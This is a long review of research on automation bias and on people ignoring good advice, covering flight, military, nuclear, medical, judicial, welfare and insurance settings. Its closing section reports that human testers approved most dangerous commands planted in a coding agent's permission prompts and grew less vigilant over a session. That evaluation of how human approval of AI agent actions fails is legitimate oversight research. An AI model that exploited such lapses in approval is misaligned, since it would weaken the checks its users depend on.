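The classic experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their simulated aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

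The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong prompt on another six. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, although their instruments contradicted every one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on an experiment with the same design and figures, only one student followed none of the wrong prompts, and almost a quarter followed all six.

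On average, the students guessed that 82% of the aid's prompts were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they obeyed it. Those who obeyed more wrong prompts were more likely to agree afterwards that the aid had let them offload responsibility (a correlation of 0.66), though they may have been looking for an explanation for their mistakes.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20% of events. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in a real cockpit, shutting down a healthy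 engine is much worse than reporting a position late.

Aviation Today describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those using paper checklists.

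In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. One reason may be that some of these errors have little to do with trust. For example, a student who misses a red gauge may have been busy with the joystick. Alberdi (2009) warns that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misdescribe their causes and lead organisations to choose training or new procedures that do not address those causes.

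### Identifying aircraft and judging nuclear warnings

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

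Participants changed their answers after AI advice 23% of the time. This figure combines right and wrong advice, so it measures how easily advice swayed people rather than how often it misled them. People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed, with an estimated 25% chance of switching, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had classified every practice aircraft correctly switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

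In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the researchers estimated that the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%, after adjusting for the cadets' better practice scores. Military training may explain the difference, but the surveys took place three years apart, and people had become much more familiar with AI in between.

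Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-use by far the bigger problem. That figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who was already right had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected from five easy rounds per cadet with AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

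In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people faced a decision more like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each crisis, they had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but two of the three groups also saw an AI assessment that put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

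In the group whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched a nuclear strike, compared with 8.8% in the group with no AI and 9.1% in the group that had seen the AI make one obvious mistake earlier.

The difference is large, but the groups were small. The percentages correspond to about 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI and 3 among 34 without it. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and nobody's life depended on their answers. No group received the same warning from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to confident advice in general rather than to a machine.

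Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop in which participants, including former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also had automated warnings about bias. Participants tended to trust AI output when it supported what they already thought and dismiss it when it didn't. If leaders do the same, AI advice would do the most harm when it confirms a mistake they have already made. But the evidence is only qualitative, and every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes between rounds.

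### Physicians and language models

Medical trials come closer to real work, because the participants are qualified and many physicians already use language models.

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians' leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those offered error-free advice.

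The planted errors presumably lowered accuracy mainly in the three cases that contained them. If the groups did equally well on the other three, physicians who received flawed advice diagnosed only about 62% of the cases with errors correctly. The errors would then have prevented about 29 correct diagnoses for every 100 flawed recommendations, even though some physicians never looked at the advice.

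This trial compared bad advice only with good advice, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone. Other experiments suggest they would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. In a mammogram-reading experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

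In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, either unaided or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The advice contained GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot.

When GPT-4 was wrong and gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists' answers matched its wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. The figure was about the same, 30%, when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, 63% to 80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, and the cases GPT-4 got wrong were not exactly the same in each format. Even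 so, the result casts some doubt on the FDA's 2022 view that software giving a single answer carries more risk of automation bias than software offering several options.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether it helps physicians to see an AI system's sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the response from an AI system called CORA, judged whether its citations supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

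In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer, so part of the difference may arise because people are more easily persuaded on questions they find difficult. Still, the result counts against assuming, as the FDA's exemption for medical software largely does, that clinicians who can inspect the basis for a recommendation will catch its errors.

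### Giving good advice too little weight

The same physicians also rejected good advice. In 171 decisions they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and they kept a wrong answer in 61 of them. The counts imply that CORA's accuracy was 87.5%, so a physician who copied its every answer would have been about five percentage points more accurate than the average physician who used judgment.

In a 2023 working paper, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported a similar result from an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is equally likely to be present or absent, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. The radiologist should then put the probability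 at 90%. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight, on a logarithmic scale, would multiply the odds by only three and arrive at 75%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. People become too confident when the two agree for the same reason, such as a misleading shadow. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have them share it.

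In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on combinations of people and AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding AI advice tended to produce the best result when people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, human involvement tended to make its results worse.

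Trials of language models with physicians mostly fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. More recent systems have helped physicians more. In a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician, though again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

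Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 US generalists real questions that other doctors had sent to specialists, and asked for a plan for each patient. Physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they frequently omitted its valuable recommendations and scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Including those recommendations would have made their plans better than both the plans they actually wrote and the AI's. Copying the AI's answer would not have been the best policy here, because the physicians knew useful things that it had missed.

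People can follow too much wrong advice and also ignore too much good advice, because both happen when they cannot tell the two apart. CORA's users adopted 64% of the correct answers that contradicted their own and 35% of the wrong ones. General scepticism would probably lower both figures, but better decisions require a wider gap between them.

### Limits of the experiments

Random assignment gives good evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes, but it is much harder to say how many it would cause at work.

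Experiments usually include wrong advice far more often than real systems give it. Half the recommendations in the aircraft experiments were wrong, as was half the advice given to the misled physicians in Pakistan. Suppose people follow 30% of wrong advice. That produces 150 mistakes per 1,000 decisions if half of all advice is wrong, but three if 1% is wrong. However, people who almost never see a system fail may follow a larger share of its mistakes. The nuclear experiment suggests this, since a single visible failure returned the launch rate to normal.

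The stakes in these experiments are also low. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, regardless of how well they identified aircraft. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to check the advice, but may also have a full waiting room and less time. Experiments that let people take 105 seconds over a nuclear crisis, or 75 minutes over six patients, do not show whether the higher stakes or the time pressure matters more.

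Several of the experiments also asked people to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. This makes it easy to measure who changed their mind, but people at work often see the machine's answer first. Someone who hasn't formed a view has no earlier answer to defend, so these experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice. They also can't measure the kind of omission errors Skitka and colleagues found, because participants nearly always received a recommendation.

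Most importantly, the sessions are too short to detect automation creep or loss of skill, which take months or years. The flight simulation lasted a little over an hour and the cadets' survey about 12 minutes.

### How large the effect is

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Students with a flight aid | 6% of prompts | 65% |
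| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians who were right at first | 12.5% | 35% |
| Undergraduate thesis on a nuclear crisis | Mostly people without expertise | One crisis in five | 31%, against 9% without AI |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 20% to 35%, depending on format | 25% to 80%, depending on format |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young adults and cadets | Half | 18% and 8% |

A reasonable guess is that qualified people with time to consider plausible wrong advice will follow it about a third of the time, but the rates vary too widely to assume that figure for a particular workplace. The highest rate for a single format, 80%, came from radiologists reading ranked lists. Apart from that result, people followed wrong advice most often in the experiments where it was rarest and least often where it was most common. The theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely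 benefit predicts this pattern, but the five experiments differ too much in their tasks and participants to confirm it.

People follow wrong advice less often when they are good at the task themselves and can see evidence against the advice. General training in AI has had mixed results. The cadets had some and resisted wrong advice fairly well, but the physicians in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of it.

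An AI system can do more good than harm even if its bad advice often misleads people. CORA's users corrected almost five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a skin complaint, since a doctor can usually change a treatment that isn't working. It would be terrible for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, where one new error could outweigh any number of corrections.

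## Field records and experiments: advice that people ignore

In some workplaces, people reject most of the software's advice. This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which control shifts steadily from people to machines, but it doesn't show that people are judging well either. A doctor who dismisses every warning unread exercises no more judgment than one who obeys them all. Good judgment would mean rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice.

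### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning about an allergy, a dose or a clash with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which means placing the order anyway.

Doctors usually override the alerts they get when ordering drugs by computer. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. For alerts about interactions between drugs, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the pooled rate at 80%, while *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put it at 90%.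 At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, staff overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted for 2023 in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

Most of the Alabama alerts were probably false alarms. Only 9.7% came from a doctor ordering the exact drug named in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70%, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

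Customising the software does not solve the problem. Erlangen University Hospital in Germany had switched off 12 of the 19 kinds of check in its medication software. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) then examined 647 alerts from the hospital, most of which the software had rated severe. Pairs of pharmacists judged 535 alerts to be factually correct, but only 105 (16% of the total) to be both correct and relevant to the patient. For example, the software warned that candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium, which is true but did not matter for a patient whose potassium was normal.

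Whether doctors were right to override is less clear. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts who checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts approved between 29% and 100% of them. The lowest approval rate for allergy alerts was 63%, but rates for drug interaction alerts ranged from zero to 95%. This spread probably reflects different standards of review as well as different alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers considered 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the prescribers who overrode most. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of heart damage. At another teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, even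 though the software had rated all of those interactions very severe.

Only five of O'Sullivan and colleagues' 44 studies looked at what happened to the patients. A doctor may also override an alert but still heed its warning, for example by prescribing the drug and then checking the patient's blood. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for overrides.

Staff in Alabama apparently did not sort good alerts from bad. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.8% even when the hospital had no record of the patient receiving the drug before. Physicians told the researchers informally that they expect the alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default. Staff accepted only 1,074 alerts all year, so if even 5% of the alerts (about 5,000) deserved action, staff overrode at least 4,000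 of those. The true share may be much lower than 5%, since the Erlangen pharmacists found none of their allergy alerts relevant.

Clinicians respond more selectively to a narrower alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of these warnings. They accepted 96% when the patient had no previous record of such drugs but 40% when the patient did, presumably because many of those patients had taken the drugs without trouble.

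### How a sepsis alarm produces 24 false alerts for each true one

Sepsis is rare enough that even a fairly accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and its second version was running in 731 US hospitals by August 2025. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays around Boston during which the model ran but staff did not see its scores.

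Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of those stays. The model flagged 62% of them in advance, about 650. It also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, about 3,830, which is roughly six false alarms for each correct alarm.

This calculation counts each patient once, however often the score crosses the threshold, but staff have to deal with every alert. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. It did about 4% of the time, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

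The model does better in hospitals that tune it to their own patients, but staff there still have to check many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that staff in four such health systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case arising in the next 12 hours. If each alert takes five minutes to check, 25 alerts take about two hours. That work could be worthwhile, because the model's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But after checking 20 false alarms in a row, a nurse has good reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

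Hospitals often respond by muting an alert for several hours after it first sounds. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the model became little better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis. Patients who later develop it often set off false alarms early in their stay, and muting the alert after those can keep staff from seeing the true one that follows.

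### Judges and risk scores

Too many alerts cannot explain why judges reject advice, because they receive only one recommendation per case. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge soon after an arrest and reports whether a checklist rates the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decides within minutes whether to require money for release. In June 2011 the state legislature recommended no money bail for low and moderate risks. Just before that, 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

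After the reform, the share of people released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their earlier habits, The Intercept (2020) reported. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac estimated that total releases could have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations. Total releases rose by only four points, less than the initial rise in releases without money bail, presumably because many of the people spared money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Judges gradually took back influence that the legislature had tried to give to the score, which is the reverse of automation creep.

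The recommendations still influenced judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases just below the high-risk cutoff, which received the new recommendation, with cases just above it, which did not. The recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to waive money bail in these borderline cases. Judges had already been using the risk level in most cases, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. Albright attributes the effect to blame, which the recommendation let judges share with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This is field evidence for the blame theory that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled. It also means that advice can have a large effect even when people reject it in about half of all cases.

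In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, which widened the racial gap. The main reason was that judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

An override is worthwhile if the judge knows something that the score missed. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They used the differences between those judges' results to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, they found that about 90% of the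 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* is also evidence against most overrides. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending.

Some overrides reflect a different aim rather than a bad prediction. In Virginia, where judges see risk scores at sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges treated young defendants leniently despite their high scores. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long considered youth a reason for mercy. A statistician would count these overrides as errors, but many judges would say they were doing their job. The scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending.

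In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make those decisions more accurate, and that following the score automatically would have made them worse. Ignoring the advice therefore did little harm in Dane County, but it did a good deal of harm in the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied.

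Risk scores sometimes change what courts do. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found that after a Texas county adopted one, more people were released without paying bail and fewer stayed in jail. But they compared people booked just before and just after the change, so they could have missed a later decline like the one in Kentucky.

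### Screeners who caught mistaken scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline overrode advice more selectively. They decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect, using the caller's account and the county's records on the family. A tool condenses those records into a risk score, and guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high.

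For a time, a technical fault gave the screeners wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) compared how they responded to correct and mistaken scores. The screeners did not catch every error, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was mistaken, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The Alabama figures show no sign that wrong advice was rejected more often than right advice.

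The screeners managed this without understanding the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that the county had told them so little about how it worked that they made a game of guessing. But they had heard the call, which gave them evidence that the score did not include. The same work cites a study in which screeners' overrides reduced the racial bias of the tool's recommendations, whereas in Kentucky human discretion added to the bias.

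### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Experiments on advice have produced two results that look contradictory. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people making numerical estimates gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

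The results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and Logg's had not. The nuclear crisis experiment fits this explanation, since people stopped deferring to the AI after one obvious mistake.

People also resisted algorithms more when a task seemed subjective, according to research cited in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) and *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). Experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than novices, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which may help explain why judges and radiologists give advice too little weight.

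These findings help explain the field records. Doctors see medication alerts turn out wrong many times a day, so they learn to dismiss them. Judges find out about only some mistaken recommendations. A released defendant who commits a crime may make the news, but nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. A judge who learns from visible mistakes will therefore come to distrust recommendations to release people much more than recommendations to jail them.

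In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they are allowed to adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the test with 280 participants and got the same result. Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference. The finding is useful if the algorithm is good and people are under-using it, but it is less reassuring for a safety rule, because having the final say may make people comfortable relying on a system without making them better at spotting its errors.

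### Defaults, reasons and hard stops

Organisations that want staff to follow advice more often can make it harder to refuse. The mildest method is a default, an option that takes effect unless somebody chooses otherwise. Kentucky's recommendation worked somewhat like a default, because a judge who wanted money bail had to give a reason for departing from it.

Giving a required reason seldom takes much effort. A Kentucky judge could say "flight risk" over the phone, and the Alabama doctors could click on the first item in a menu. Some institutions ask for more. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override certain scores. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made physicians enter a password to override some drug-interaction alerts (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, 2015). A 2026 review,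 *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, notes that the evidence for requiring justifications comes from single hospitals.

A hard stop is the strictest kind of alert, because the software blocks the order and the doctor cannot override it on the spot. Poly and colleagues think hard stops could reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them judiciously. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop that blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the combination after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of alerts in the control group. But four patients had to wait for treatment they needed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

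Hard stops are dangerous when most alerts are false. If the Erlangen software had enforced all 647 alerts that pharmacists examined, it would have held up treatment 542 times over an alert that was wrong or did not matter for that patient. A hard stop might still be sensible for a few combinations that are almost never justified.

Software with a hard stop is no longer purely advisory. It cannot prescribe anything, but it can block what the doctor prescribes, so it controls that part of the decision. Requiring a password or a supervisor's approval falls in between, because the doctor or screener can still refuse the software's advice, but doing so takes time and requires an explanation. A hospital could adopt these measures one at a time, each for good safety reasons, and end up with software that decides what doctors may order.

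### Overuse and under-use in one workplace

The same person can ignore a system's warnings and still rely on it too much. In the Erlangen study, pharmacists on ward rounds made 244 interventions to improve patients' treatment. The software prompted 86 of them, and the pharmacists made the other 158 without a prompt. A doctor who skipped the alerts but assumed that a prescription without an alert was safe would have missed both the problems the software caught and the ones only the pharmacists found.

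Staff may also dismiss nearly everything from one system and accept nearly everything from another. Suppose a clinic accepts 2% of its allergy alerts and 98% of the doses that a second program suggests, and receives equal numbers of each. Its overall acceptance rate is 50%, which looks like healthy scepticism. But if dismissing true alerts harms ten patients a year and accepting wrong doses harms ten others, the errors add up to 20 harmed patients rather than cancelling out.

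For similar reasons, another 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. The clinic in this example needs to remove false allergy alerts and get staff to check more of the doses, and a general message about trusting software would not do both.

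## Field records: advice that people almost always approve

In other workplaces, people approve nearly everything the software proposes. This may be because the advice is good, so these records are most useful where somebody knows which advice was wrong.

### Spain's VioGén risk scores

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner or former partner, a police officer asks her questions and enters the answers into a program called VioGén. The program rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Her protection depends on the rating. Police occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores and give women with the highest scores an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

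Officers can raise a score by hand if they see more danger, but they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), although police are trained to overrule the program when the evidence warrants it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes from the 95% figure that the algorithm in effect makes the decision. Officers raised scores even less often when they felt overworked, according to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database, which is consistent with the workload explanation.

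Spain's interior ministry says that about 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the system had assessed. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of those killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk.

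These women needed more protection than they got, but the figures don't show that the officers should have known it. A low rating can be accurate even when harm follows, because "low risk" may mean a 14% chance of harm. If most women receive low ratings, many of the deaths would be among them even if the scores were fairly accurate. The figures also don't show how often an officer heard something alarming that the questionnaire left out, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County sometimes did, and kept the score anyway. The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025.

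### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Polish employment offices interviewed unemployed people and entered their answers into a program, which assigned each person to one of three profiles. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, point out that the system shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal.

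Clerks could change a profile, but HIIG says the rules made this difficult. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases. It suggested that clerks lacked time, feared their superiors' reaction or believed the calculation was objective. These explanations are plausible but unmeasured. Clerks could also have changed the result by choosing different answers during the interview, which would not count as an override.

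Nobody can calculate how many wrong profiles the clerks accepted, because the profiles were categories for rationing help and had no agreed correct answer. But the clerks changed very few profiles, which is good evidence that the program controlled the decisions in practice.

The system ended for a different reason. In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the law for allowing the use of personal data without proper safeguards. The tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

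### Insurance denials signed in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing refusals in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx picked out claims for tests or procedures that did not match Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. Company documents showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

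Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody went without care. The last point is fair, though the patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's response does not explain how a doctor could judge a claim in about a second. The refusals might all have been correct, but the doctor's signature is not evidence that they were.

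An independent reviewer overturned one of Cigna's refusals, for a blood test, after the patient, himself a doctor, spent months appealing. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. Patients in California have since sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead. A California law in force since January 2025 reserves decisions about medical necessity to licensed professionals but sets no minimum time for each decision.

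### AI agents that ask permission

A coding agent may propose a command, such as deleting a folder, and run it once the user approves. The agent is therefore more than an advisory system, but the user's task is the same.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic published the figure in August to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. It acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They see far fewer plans than prompts, and a plan may be easier to judge than a line of code, but they may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer another.

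Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands, which the approval rate doesn't measure. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

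Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Six is a small number, but the difference fits Ghanem's warning that people and software tend to miss the same things.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused safe commands, only how often they approved unsafe ones.

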